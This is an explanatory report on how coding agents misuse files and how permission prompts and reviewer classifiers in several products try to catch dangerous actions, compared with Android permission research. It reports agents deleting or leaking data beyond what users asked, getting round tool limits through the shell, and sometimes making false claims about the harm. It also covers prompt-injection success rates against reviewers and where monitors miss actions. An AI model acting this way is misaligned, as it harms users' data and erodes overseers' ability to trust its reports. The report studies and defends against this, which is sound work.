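Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026, as groundwork for YoloFS, a file system that holds back an agent's changes until a person has reviewed them. Of these reports, 205 are GitHub issues, 31 come from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blogs and 11 from the US National Vulnerability Database. The team left out duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

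Of the 290 reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 describe a demonstrated attack, and 83 describe a weakness with no demonstrated harm. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand to work out their categories, then had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its output.

The percentages below are based on the 207 reports of harm or demonstrated attacks, excluding those that lacked the relevant information. The row on whether the user noticed adds up to 101% because of rounding.

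| Question | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Overwrote or corrupted files 44%, deleted files 39%, leaked secrets 17% |
| How did it react? | Carried on as if nothing had happened 68%, recognized the harm and apologized 21%, made false claims about it 11% |
| Did the user notice? | At once 83%, later 10%, not at all 8% |
| Could the user recover? | Easily 31%, with substantial effort 29%, only partly or not at all 40% |

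Most agents carried on, which is less surprising than it sounds because the model receives only what a command prints, and a program can destroy a file without printing anything about it. But better output would not always help. Wang and colleagues had a model examine 164 harmful runs from their reconstructions. In 64 of them, the agent had already read output that revealed the danger, such as a list of empty placeholders, but acted without ever naming the danger.

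Zhong and colleagues also sorted all 290 reports by cause, and a report could have more than one. The model's mistakes were a cause in 168 reports, the harness in 218, and the user's part in approvals in 105. In 80 reports, the user had turned approvals off. In 31, a prompt appeared but lacked the information the user needed to judge the command.

The researchers attribute 52 reports to what they call "effect-blind" filters, which compare the text of a command with a list of patterns and then allow it, block it or ask the user. A list of forbidden commands is never complete, because many different commands can delete the same file. A permitted command can also have very different effects, depending on its arguments and the state of the system when it runs. An allow rule for `npm start`, like the one in the shop example, has this problem.

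The shop accident would not have qualified for the study because it damaged no file. Within the sample, leaked secrets come closest to an outbound effect. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a later leak that, like the shop accident, began with something missing. A coding assistant could not find its configuration file, so it read all the computer's environment variables instead and exposed live passwords.

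### What reports cannot show about frequency

Deletions account for 39% of the 290 reports, but nobody knows how many agent sessions produced those reports, so the figure can't be used to estimate how likely an agent is to delete a user's files. The counts of 97 reports about Claude Code and 61 about Codex also don't show which is safer, because they depend on how many people use each product and where they complain.

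Selection also affects the percentages. People are more likely to write about a lost photo archive than about a file they restored in ten seconds, so the 40% figure for lasting loss is probably too high for agents' mishaps in general. The 83% figure for users who noticed at once is largely a result of how the cases were collected, since people who never notice a loss cannot report it. The cases in which the user stayed unaware came from security researchers.

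The apparent cause of harm can even depend on who reports it. Wang and colleagues built a separate catalog of agent incidents, including 72 cases of real-world harm and 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on commercial products. No attacker was involved in 62 of the 72 real-world cases, but one was involved in 88 of the 89 demonstrations. In a catalog made mostly from researchers' work, the main danger would therefore seem to be malicious instructions, while in one made from users' complaints it would seem to be ordinary mistakes, such as acting on the wrong database.

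Individual reports can be wrong as well. When the team checked 253 of them against the most detailed source available, it corrected 76. Two conflicted with their sources altogether. One was a story that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, which the broadcaster's own investigation attributed to human error.

Across all 108 of their reconstructions, Wang and colleagues found that the five models repeated the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs, depending on the model, and in at most 1% of control runs. These rates are good evidence that a hidden hazard causes harm, but they don't measure how often developers encounter one, because every reconstructed situation had already gone wrong for somebody.

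Anthropic has said that its internal log of agent misbehaviour includes attempts to change the structure of a production database. Other events are never logged. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes a team whose agents ran without command approval on machines that could reach production databases. Two of the agents deleted tables there. Both tables were temporary ones that a developer had just created and meant to rebuild, so the deletions did no harm and the company did not record a security incident. The same access could have destroyed live data if a command had named a different table.

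## What coding agents ask permission for, and how well reviewers judge it

Whether the shop's developer would have seen a prompt for `npm start` depends on which product she was using and its *permission mode*, the setting for which actions the harness can take without her approval. In some modes, she must approve every edit and nearly every command. In others, a second model approves or blocks actions for her, or they run without approval.

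### What each product asks about

The table shows the main permission modes of five products as of late 2026: Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Google's Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot in the VS Code editor. The last column shows what each product's treatment of shell commands would mean for the shop's `npm start` if the developer has no allow rule for it.

| Product and mode | Edit inside the project | Shell command | `npm start` |
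|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | No check | A second model decides, except on read-only commands | The second model decides |
| Claude Code, Manual | Asks | Asks, except on read-only commands | Asks |
| Claude Code, accept edits | No check | Asks, except on read-only commands and common file commands such as `mv` and `rm` inside the project | Asks |
| Codex, Ask for approval | No check | Runs in a sandbox, and asks if the command needs to leave it | Runs in the sandbox, and asks if it needs the internet |
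| Codex, Auto-review | No check | Runs in a sandbox, and a second model decides if the command needs to leave it | Runs in the sandbox, and the second model decides on internet use |
| Cursor, Auto-review | No check | Runs in a sandbox where possible, otherwise a second model decides | The same |
| Cursor, Allowlist | No check | Asks, unless sandboxing is on and the sandbox supports the command | The same |
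| Gemini CLI, default | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| Gemini CLI, auto-edit | No check | Asks | Asks |
| GitHub Copilot | Asks | Built-in rules decide whether to ask | Probably asks |

Before a change in 2026, Claude Code's default was manual mode, which asks before most edits, commands and network requests. According to Anthropic's documentation, interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code now start in auto mode on every plan, unless the user or an administrator has chosen another mode.

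Codex relies more on its sandbox. OpenAI's permissions page recommends "Ask for approval" for most tasks. Despite its name, this mode lets Codex edit project files and run routine local commands without asking. Codex asks before it uses the internet or goes beyond the project folder. Under a stricter policy called "untrusted", it used to ask before running any command outside a trusted set. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026) reports that OpenAI has retired this policy, so a user who wants a prompt for a particular command now has to write a rule that forces one. In the shop, `npm start` would run without a prompt, and Codex would ask only after the sandbox had blocked the connection to the mail provider. The developer would at least learn from that prompt that the program had tried to use the network.

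Cursor's *run modes* describes a choice between a fixed list of trusted commands, a reviewing model, and no checks. In the mode with the reviewing model, according to Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode*, commands on the list run immediately, others run in the sandbox if they can, and the model judges only the rest. For Gemini CLI, Google's *Core concepts* and *Policy engine* describe a default mode that requires approval for both edits and commands, and an auto-edit mode that requires it only for commands.

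The entries for Copilot and for edits in Cursor come from a comparison of six harnesses by Zhong and colleagues, and either product may have changed since. They found that Copilot filters shell commands with 122 built-in rules in about 5,600 lines of code.

Most of these modes allow edits inside the project and mainly check commands. This is sensible because Git can restore an edit. But a mode that requires approval for edits covers only the harness's own edit tool, and shell commands can change files too. Zhong and colleagues found that in 77 of their 290 reports of file misuse, the shell let the agent bypass a restriction on a built-in tool. For example, an agent that could not open a file with the reading tool printed it with `cat`.

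Claude Code ("bypassPermissions"), Codex ("Full access"), Cursor ("Run Everything") and Gemini CLI ("yolo") each also have a mode that asks permission for almost nothing.

### What an allow rule covers

One allow rule in Gemini CLI's documentation lets commands that begin with `git status` run without a prompt. This is about as safe as a rule can be, because the command has much the same effect every time.

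`npm run` can run any script named in `package.json`, so a rule that allows the command covers every script now in the file and any that the agent adds later. If the developer's mode also allows edits without approval, the agent can write a script and then run it without a prompt at either step.

A rule for `python` is broader still, because it covers any script file and any code the agent types on the command line with the `-c` option. Such a program can delete files, send web requests or start other programs, including ones the developer has no rule for. The harness checks the first word or two of the command once, when it starts, and the rule then covers everything the program does.

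Developers can create such rules almost by accident. Zhong and colleagues reproduce a Codex permission prompt for a small script that replaces one word in one file outside the project. One option was to approve the script and stop being asked about `sed -i`, a command that edits files in place. A user who chose that option to get past a harmless change would no longer be asked before later uses of `sed -i` on other files.

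Broad allow rules are common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written an allow rule for shell commands by hand, and that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as `python` or `node`, which Anthropic considers practically the same as allowing any command. Nearly everyone who wrote a rule therefore wrote a very broad one, if both percentages refer to all active users, as the wording suggests. A quarter of interactive sessions began in the mode that bypasses permissions.

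Some OpenAI staff have similar habits. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of Codex users at the company allowed every command beginning with `python`. One configuration file always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, which starts another Codex without a sandbox or approval prompts.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises users to write precise rules, such as one for `cargo test` rather than one for `python`. This keeps the agent from using the rule to run a program it wrote itself. Precise rules give less protection against run-time effects. In the reconstructed Replit incident, a rule for exactly `make test` would have let the harmful command through.

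### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

In auto mode, Claude Code replaces most permission prompts with a *classifier*, a model that allows or blocks proposed actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers. An action goes through them in order until one determines whether it can run.

1. The harness compares the action with a fixed list of tools that cannot change anything, such as file reading and text search, and with the user's own rules. A match usually settles the matter.
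2. If the action creates or edits a file inside the project folder, it goes ahead without a check. Anthropic's reason is that the developer can review such changes later in version control. The current documentation makes an exception for certain protected paths.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier. This includes most shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services, and changes to files elsewhere on the machine.

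While auto mode is on, Claude Code suspends its broadest allow rules, such as those for all shell commands, interpreters and package managers' run commands, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the classifier. Narrow rules stay in force. Anthropic's example is a rule that allows exactly `npm test`.

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it outputs a single token, in effect "yes" or "no", and is instructed to block when in doubt. Most actions pass this stage and take almost no time to check. If the first stage blocks an action, the same model examines the same input again and reasons step by step before deciding.

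Anthropic tried the system on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees. The quick filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the second stage cut these false alarms to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the full system missed 17%, compared with 6.6% for the quick filter alone. With only 52 cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

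In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed changes) has not agreed to a forced push, which overwrites the history on the server.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls apart from read-only lookups, and the project's `CLAUDE.md`, a file of standing instructions. Claude Code removes the agent's own prose so that it cannot lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also removes tool results, which are the output of reading files, fetching pages and running commands. This protects against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read.

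Anthropic acknowledges a drawback to removing tool results. If the agent wants to cancel "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the name in a list or made it up. But in Anthropic's tests, performance on the overeager cases fell when the team added the agent's prose and the tool results to the input.

The classifier's instructions tell it to judge an action's real effect and not just its wording. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier is supposed to evaluate the script, which it can do because the agent's tool call contained the script's text.

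Anthropic also supplies a long list of actions to block by default, several of which would have been relevant to the incidents described earlier. They include database migrations in production and `terraform destroy`, the command that deleted Grigorev's course platform. Another is forced deletion of a folder named by a variable whose value does not appear in the conversation. The agent can try again with the actual path in place of the variable, which shows what the command would delete. The user can override some of these blocks by naming the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous.

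A blocked agent receives a reason and usually looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

### The shop under automatic review

Nobody has run the shop example through auto mode, so what follows is inferred from Anthropic's description. The three edits would go through unchecked because they are inside the project. The command `npm start` would go to the classifier, along with the developer's request for a "back in stock" notice and the text of the edits.

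One of the edits contains `mailer.send`, so the classifier could work out that the program might send mail, but not that the mail would go to customers, because the default of "live" is in the settings loader, which the agent did not change. Even if the agent had read that file, the classifier's input would include neither the read nor its result. The input also lacks the contents of `.env` and the length of the queue. In effect, the classifier has the same diffs and command as the developer, but she might also have remembered putting a real mail key on her laptop.

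If the developer had an allow rule for exactly `npm start`, the classifier would probably not check the command. Claude Code keeps a similar rule for `npm test` in force, and a matching rule takes precedence over the classifier.

Even if the classifier predicted that the shop would use the mail key, that might not help, because the default policy allows the agent to read `.env` and send a credential to the service it belongs to. The exception is reasonable, since almost any web application does the same when it starts.

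Claude Code does look up the missing fact for one type of command. Before a command such as `git reset --hard`, which discards uncommitted changes, the harness runs `git status` to check for uncommitted work and passes the result to the classifier. The harness's programmers could build this check because they knew in advance which fact decides whether the command is harmful, whereas for `npm start` that fact differs from project to project.

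A developer can supply some of these facts. She could warn in `CLAUDE.md`, which the classifier receives, that the shop sends real mail unless `MAIL_MODE` is set to prevent it. She could also tell the agent not to send any mail, and the classifier would treat that as a reason to block. But Claude Code may drop that instruction when it shortens a long conversation, and the classifier would still have to infer that it applies to `npm start`.

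The reviewing models in Codex and Cursor have access to more information. Codex's reviewer receives tool outputs, which could include the line with "live" if the agent had opened the settings loader. It can also run its own read-only checks, although OpenAI notes that it rarely does. Cursor's classifier can search and read files on the user's machine, such as a script that a command would run. Either reviewer might therefore find the default. But neither reviews a command that stays inside the sandbox, and reading files would not necessarily reveal how many notices were waiting in a database.

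More context also gives an attacker more ways to influence the reviewer. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned to test this, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Auto-review mode. Anthropic's latest models resisted nearly all the attacks even without auto mode, with an average success rate of 0.09%, so the difference can't be attributed to the narrower input. Automatic review made a large difference for the OpenAI model, since 19.03% of the attacks succeeded without it. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results, so the figure for Codex may be out of date.

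### How often people catch a dangerous command

Anthropic made auto mode the default after comparing it with users' own decisions. Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, up from the 93% the company reported in an earlier engineering post. Anthropic takes this as a sign of *approval fatigue*, the tendency to stop reading prompts after seeing too many.

A high approval rate alone is weak evidence that users aren't paying attention, since most commands are harmless and an attentive user would approve nearly all of them. OpenAI's automatic reviewer also approves almost every action it reviews. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. It denied seven, and in four of those cases Codex found a safer way to continue without involving the user.

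Anthropic compares permission prompts with plans, which Claude Code can propose after researching a task and before changing anything. Users reject 39% of plans and 3% of permission prompts. The difference is consistent with fatigue but doesn't measure it, because users may reject a plan over a design choice, such as the layout of a page.

A controlled experiment provides more direct evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a prepared environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

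| | Testers | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands blocked | 143 of 1,053 (13.6%) | 937 of 1,053 (89%) |
| Blocked by this side only | 6 | 800 |
| Effect of a longer session | About 17% blocked early on, about 5% after 50 or more prompts | No change |

The gap is too large to be due to chance, but the set-up probably made people look worse than they are at work. The testers were not in their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted the files. Some may have assumed that a test environment was safe by design. Each tester received only one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people at different points and doesn't show how the same people changed as they tired. The company was also testing its own product and chose the comparison.

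Even if people were three times as attentive in real projects, they would still have missed more than half of the planted commands. No correction for the artificial setting seems likely to bring them close to 89%.

The result is less informative about the shop, because an attentive reader could have recognized the danger of the planted commands from their text. The text of `npm start` shows no danger, so the testers' 13.6% is probably an optimistic estimate for commands like it. The classifier's 89% does not apply to such commands either, because it also depended on danger that was visible in the command. Separate experiments have tested approvers on commands whose text conceals the harm.

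Auto mode can stop some outbound effects. In an incident inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked the attempt. Claude's action included the destination, whereas the command in the shop example contained neither the mail provider's address nor the list of recipients.

From May to June 2026, Anthropic also studied real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for it. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as severe as deleting rows from a production database. The share in auto mode was 2.4%.

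Unlike the experiment, this comparison involves real work, but users chose their own modes. Those working on production systems may have preferred manual approval because their work was riskier. Both figures are also percentages of flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more readily in auto mode, its percentage would be lower even if the two modes were equally safe. The data give no reason to think that auto mode is more dangerous than manual approval, but they can't show that switching modes would cut serious harm by more than half.

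OpenAI's tests of its own reviewer point in a similar direction. Trębacz and colleagues report that it correctly denied 90.3% of synthetic cases of overeager behaviour, including unintended data transfers and irreversible operations. Its 99.1% approval rate on real requests is harder to interpret because the team measured it on requests that users had already approved. The reviewer scored well whenever it agreed with those users, including any who had approved requests without reading them.

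### Careful with code, less careful with actions

The best evidence from outside the companies is a survey of 203 developers by Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*. The researchers asked each developer both how carefully they reviewed an agent's code and how often they approved its actions without close review. About half, 105 people, carefully reviewed most or all of the code. Of these, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

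Developers gave the least scrutiny to requests for access to the internet, outside services and connected tools. Some 36% often approved these without close review, compared with 21% for requests to read passwords and other sensitive files. This is unfortunate because a request to use the network is often the last prompt before an action has effects outside the machine.

Developers who knew about the risks tended to review less carefully. Among those who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had heard of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they did because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more carelessly.

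These are self-reports from volunteers, and developers may misjudge their own habits. The survey also has no record of what anyone approved, so it can't show how many quick approvals were mistakes. Still, its results agree with those of Anthropic's experiment on the main point, and the researchers who ran the survey had no product to defend.

Fatigue also leads people to remove the checks. Trębacz and colleagues built Auto-review partly because users who tire of prompts switch to Full Access, which removes the sandbox's limits. Zhong and colleagues describe a Cursor user who turned off delete protection so the agent could remove some duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

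### What a person should still review

*The End of Code Review* (2026) goes furthest in arguing against human review. It argues that people cannot find subtle errors in hundreds of plausible lines and will approve code because it looks right and the tests pass. It therefore proposes that an independent agent review the code, but would still involve a person when the agents are unsure or a change crosses an explicit risk threshold.

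The companies that sell automatic review also acknowledge its limits. Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves during high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Cursor calls its version a "best-effort convenience, not a security boundary". Developers seem to want to be consulted on high-stakes changes too, since 65% of those surveyed by Wu and colleagues wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code.

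A plan is a good thing for a person to review because it comes before the work and there is only one to read. Reading it can also prompt the reviewer to supply facts that no model has. If the agent had proposed adding the notice and then starting the shop to check it, the developer might have remembered the mail key and asked where the mails would go. She would have had to think of it then, because the first option for approving a plan in Claude Code normally also switches the session to auto mode.

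For later steps, Claude Code has *ask rules*, which force a prompt even in auto mode. The developer could write one for `npm start` and let the classifier handle the rest. She would then see one prompt instead of dozens, and the experiment suggests people do somewhat better when they have seen fewer. But the testers blocked only about 17% even early in a session, so fewer prompts alone are unlikely to be enough.

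The shop's developer would also need to know that the command needed a rule. Advice to review high-stakes changes personally is good for someone about to migrate a production database, but she had no reason to consider a routine start on her own laptop high-stakes.

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four types of action without scrutiny, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. The researchers suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check before they approve. An ask rule for `npm start` would bring back the permission prompt, but the prompt would still show only those two words.

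## Phone permissions: from asking at installation to asking at use

Smartphone makers had to decide when to ask users for permission, and what to show them, long before coding agents existed. Android at first listed an app's permissions before installation, and later began asking for the sensitive ones only when the app first needed them. Researchers have measured how well both designs work with ordinary users, and their results give some idea of how much a later prompt would have helped in the shop.

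On a traditional desktop computer, a program can do whatever its user can do. A phone app starts with few permissions and has to get others, such as access to the address book, through the operating system.

### A list before anything runs

In early versions of Android, developers declared the permissions an app needed in a file inside the app. The user saw the list on the last page before installation and could either accept all of it or cancel. Android 2.2 defined 134 permissions, including `INTERNET`, `READ_CONTACTS` and `SEND_SMS`. The list showed what the app could do once installed, but not when or why.

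In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues tested whether users noticed and understood these lists. They surveyed 308 Android users online and interviewed 25 others in a coffee shop, watching each one install an app on their own phone. They did not reveal their interest in security until the end.

In the survey, 17.5% of respondents said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. The proportion was almost the same at the coffee shop, where four of the 24 people whose behavior the researchers could classify looked at the list. Ten knew about the list but ignored it, and ten did not know that the page listed permissions. Three of the ten who knew about the list but ignored it said they used to read such lists.

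Understanding was also poor. Each survey respondent answered three multiple-choice questions about permissions, and only 8 of 302 got all three right. To count as right, an answer had to include every correct option and no wrong ones. Only 11% gave a fully correct answer for `INTERNET`, which lets an app send information to its maker's server and load advertisements. When people in the coffee shop explained the same permission in their own words, 68% got it right. Most people seem to have had a fair idea of what internet access is, but few survey respondents connected it with both consequences.

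The researchers also asked the people in the coffee shop whether a specific app on their phone could send text messages without their knowledge. Nine of the 25 answered correctly, which is no better than guessing. Eleven thought an app could send texts when it had no permission to, some because they assumed that internet access or a permission about phone calls included texting. To work out what an app can't do, a user has to know which permissions are missing from its list, and hardly anyone can remember all 134. The missing `MAIL_MODE` entry in the shop's `.env` file was easy to overlook for the same reason.

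Felt and colleagues did not consider the lists a complete failure. Five of the 25 people knew about the lists and understood them reasonably well, and two of the five had cancelled an installation because of what they read. A few users like these can protect many others by writing reviews in the app store. The shop's developer could not have relied on other users' warnings, because nobody else was going to start the shop with her `.env` file and her copy of the queue.

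### Following data to the network

The install-time list left open what apps did with their permissions. Enck, Gilbert and colleagues (2010), in *TaintDroid*, built a modified version of Android to find out. It tracks private data through a running app in three steps:

1. When an app reads something private, such as the phone's location, the system attaches a label to the value.
2. The label spreads to whatever the app computes from that value, and to files and messages that contain it.
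3. When the app passes labelled data to the network, the system logs the type of data, the app and the destination.

The researchers started with 1,100 popular free apps and found 358 that had permission to use the internet and at least one of location, camera and microphone. They picked 30 of these at random and tried each app's features by hand. Fifteen sent the user's location to advertising or analytics companies without asking. Only two of the 15 showed a license agreement when first opened, and neither mentioned the practice. Two apps sent the phone number and the SIM card's serial number to their own servers, and one of them did so immediately after installation, before the user had opened the app.

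These apps had permission to read the data and to use the internet. Someone who allowed an app to use her location for a map could not tell that the coordinates would also go to an advertiser.

In 2014 the team published an extended version of the paper, which repeats the test on newer releases of the same apps. Only 18 of the 30 were still available and able to run, and about the same share of them used private data suspiciously as in the first test. Of the 15 apps that had sent locations to advertising or analytics companies, eight were still in the store, and three of those still sent them. The other five may have stopped, or may not have done it during the test. This uncertainty is a weakness of watching programs run, because the log contains only what happened during that run.

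Enck and colleagues accept this weakness because an app's source code often doesn't determine how the app will use private data, just as the shop's code didn't determine where its emails would go.

A similar tracker on the developer's laptop could have labelled the customers' addresses when the server read them from the database, and reported them as they were sent to the mail provider. It would give the same report on the production server, where the shop is supposed to send these mails. TaintDroid also flagged 37 transmissions that were clearly legitimate, such as requests for maps. Because it logs data as it leaves, the developer would have learned about the mails too late to stop them, unless the tracker also held them back.

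### Code that arrives after the review

Google began checking apps submitted to its store in 2012. Poeplau, Fratantonio and colleagues (2014), in *Execute This!*, describe a basic limit of such checks. An app can download more code after installation, and a reviewer can't examine that code beforehand. The store can't reject every app that loads code later, because many legitimate apps do so for good reasons. Of the 1,632 popular apps the team studied, 9.25% loaded code in a way that would have let an attacker replace it.

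Like an app submitted to the app store, a diff leaves out things that the program will use later. The app store's problem is partly deception, because the author of a malicious app can deliberately keep the harmful part out of the review, but nobody hid anything in the shop.

Poeplau and colleagues proposed that Android itself check the additional code when an app loads it. The code is on the phone by then, so it can be checked. The equivalent in the shop would be a check after the server loads its settings and before it sends the first mail.

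### Asking at first use

Apple's iOS already asked for permission the first time an app tried to use something sensitive, and Android adopted this approach in version 6.0, released in 2015. *Permissions on Android*, Google's current guidance for developers, recommends asking as late as possible. A voice-messaging app, for instance, should request microphone access only after the user has pressed the button to send a voice message, so that the user knows what the request is for. Android calls permissions requested this way *run-time permissions*. It still grants "normal" permissions, which it considers low-risk, automatically at installation.

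In its basic form, this system asks once and then applies the answer whenever the same app requests the same kind of data. A user who shares her location to find a restaurant may therefore also share it later, when the app is in the background. The stored answer works much like an allow rule in a coding agent.

Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015), in *Android Permissions Remystified*, measured how often apps use protected resources when the user can't see that the apps are running. They gave 36 people modified phones to use as their own for a week, and logged 27 million requests for these resources, or over 100,000 per person per day. In 75% of these requests, the user had no sign that the app was running. The screen was off in 60% of them.

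At the end of the week, the researchers showed participants screenshots of what they had been doing when an app made a request. Participants wanted to block 35% of these 423 requests, and 30 of the 36 wanted to block at least one. The most common reason was that the request seemed unrelated to the app's purpose. For example, one participant could not see why an alarm clock needed a location.

The study found that asking every time is impractical for most resources, although it would avoid relying on an old answer. The table gives the average number of requests per person per day for four kinds of sensitive access. An app counts as visible if the user was using it or had another sign that it was running, such as a notification.

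| Resource | Requests per day | While the app was visible |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 10,960 | 2,205 |
| Stored text messages | 611 | 486 |
| Browser history | 19 | 14 |
| Sending a text message | 8 | 7 |

A prompt before every outgoing text would have meant only about eight interruptions a day, whereas nobody could answer 11,000 questions a day about location. Sending a text was the only clearly outbound effect of the four, and also the rarest. This suggests that a system could ask every time an app sends a message, even if it can't ask every time an app reads something. However, the figures come from 36 people in 2014 and count only texts sent through the phone's own text service, not messages that apps sent over the internet.

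### Predicting the answer from context

Wijesekera and colleagues explain the unwanted requests with *contextual integrity*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that whether a flow of information is acceptable depends on the norms of the situation. A patient expects her doctor to share her test results with a specialist but not with her employer. Labelling the results "private" or "shareable" would miss this difference, because the results are the same in both cases.

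The theory fits the shop well, because the code should email a customer a notice when it runs on the production server but shouldn't send that customer the same notice when it runs on a developer's laptop during a test. A permission that only controls whether the shop may send email can't distinguish the two cases.

In a second study, *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2017), the team tried to make a phone take context into account. They recorded 131 people's phone use for an average of 32 days. About once a day, a prompt appeared on each participant's phone when an app had just used a sensitive permission, asking whether they would have allowed it. Participants said no to 60% of the 4,224 prompts. Their answers did not change what the app could do, and they would probably refuse less often if a refusal could break an app.

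The researchers then calculated how often different policies would have matched these answers. The figures are for the median participant.

| Policy | Agreement with the user |
|---|---|
| Allow everything after installation | 25% |
| Ask at first use and remember the answer | 85% |
| Predict from context, after 12 prompts | 97% |

Asking at first use was a large improvement, but it worked better for some people than for others. About half the participants allowed nearly everything or refused nearly everything, and for them a remembered answer was right 93% of the time. The other participants' answers varied, depending partly on whether the app was visible, and for them the remembered answer was right only 64% of the time.

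Asking again whenever an app's visibility changed raised the number of prompts from about 12 to about 16 over the study but left agreement at 83%. The predictive model did better because it combined several clues, including the type of permission, the app on the screen and the user's earlier answers in similar situations. It started from other people's answers and adjusted to each new user over the first 12 prompts. The team tested it only on recorded answers and assumed that no app would try to fool it.

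Such a model predicts what a user wants, but it would not have helped the shop's developer. She clearly did not want to email 4,200 customers from her laptop. Yet a model trained on her earlier decisions, which included hundreds of approved starts of the same shop on the same machine, would have approved this one with high confidence.

### When pressing the button is the permission

Roesner, Kohno and colleagues (2012), in *User-Driven Access Control*, tried to do without most permission prompts. They argue that a user who presses a camera button has already shown that she wants to take a picture, so a dialog asking whether the app may use the camera adds nothing. In their design, pressing the button grants the permission. An app can place the button on its screen, but only the operating system can draw it and receive the press.

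To prevent trickery, the system accepts only real user input, and the button works only after it has been fully visible in the same place for at least 200 milliseconds. Without that delay, an app could make the button appear under a finger about to tap something else.

The grant can also be very narrow. When the user presses the button for a single photo, the system takes the picture and gives it to the app. The app never controls the camera, so it can't use the permission later, when the camera is pointing at something else. For a video, access lasts until the user stops recording.

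The researchers examined 100 popular Android apps to see how much of an app's normal work this could cover. Of the 143 uses of sensitive resources they found, 62% needed access only in direct response to something the user did. Only five apps needed permanent access. Android has since moved some way in this direction. Gadget Hacks reports that version 17 has a location button, which replaces the dialog with a tap and grants no lasting permission.

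A back-in-stock notice is harder to fit into this design, because it goes out when a product returns, without anyone pressing a button. Roesner and colleagues propose scheduled access for some such cases, so a user could, for example, let an app text a rent reminder each month. They also asked 186 people about an app that replies to missed calls by text. Such an app could send texts at any time, but 62% believed that the system let it do so only after a missed call, and 74% thought that it should work this way. People seem to want conditional permissions, and a suitable condition for the shop would be that it can mail customers only from the production server.

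*User Interactions and Permission Use on Android* comes to a similar conclusion about background work, recommending that it be authorized separately from what an app does in response to the user. A coding agent makes this separation harder. *Overhaul*, by Onarlioglu, Robertson and Kirda, tried to bring permissions based on user input to traditional operating systems. With the coding agent, however, the developer's last input was a request for a "back in stock" notice. The agent chose to run `npm start`, and none of her clicks or keystrokes corresponded to sending an email.

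### Permission to read and permission to send

Most phone prompts concern the data or device an app wants to use, and few concern where the data will go afterwards. An official Android list from the time of version 6.0, archived as *Many permissions are designated as PROTECTION_NORMAL*, puts `INTERNET` among the normal permissions. Android grants these without a prompt, and the user can't revoke them. In most countries, iOS also lets apps use the internet without a general permission prompt.

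An app that sends someone's contacts to an unknown server therefore needs permission to read the contacts, but not to connect to the server. If the user has already allowed access to the contacts for a good reason, the system does not ask again before the app sends them off the phone. The apps in the TaintDroid study could send locations to advertisers in the same way.

The omission is deliberate. Roesner and colleagues left network access out of their own design because they believed that judging it was too much to ask of most users. They suggested that an app could instead give the operating system a list of the domains it needs, without showing it to the user. Almost every app connects to the internet, often to several companies, and a user who saw the addresses would rarely know what they meant. However, a patch for one variant of Android, in a repository hosted by Hack Liberty (2022),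 moves `INTERNET` into the category that requires a prompt.

Phone makers have since added prompts for two narrower cases. One is access to the local network, which connects devices such as printers and televisions in a home. Apple introduced a prompt for this in 2020. On Android, any app with the `INTERNET` permission could reach these devices until recently. According to Android Developers' *Local network permission*, apps built for Android 17 or later can't by default. The developer can either request a new run-time permission or use a *picker*, a list drawn by the system from which the user chooses a device. With the picker, the app can connect to the chosen device without the broader permission.

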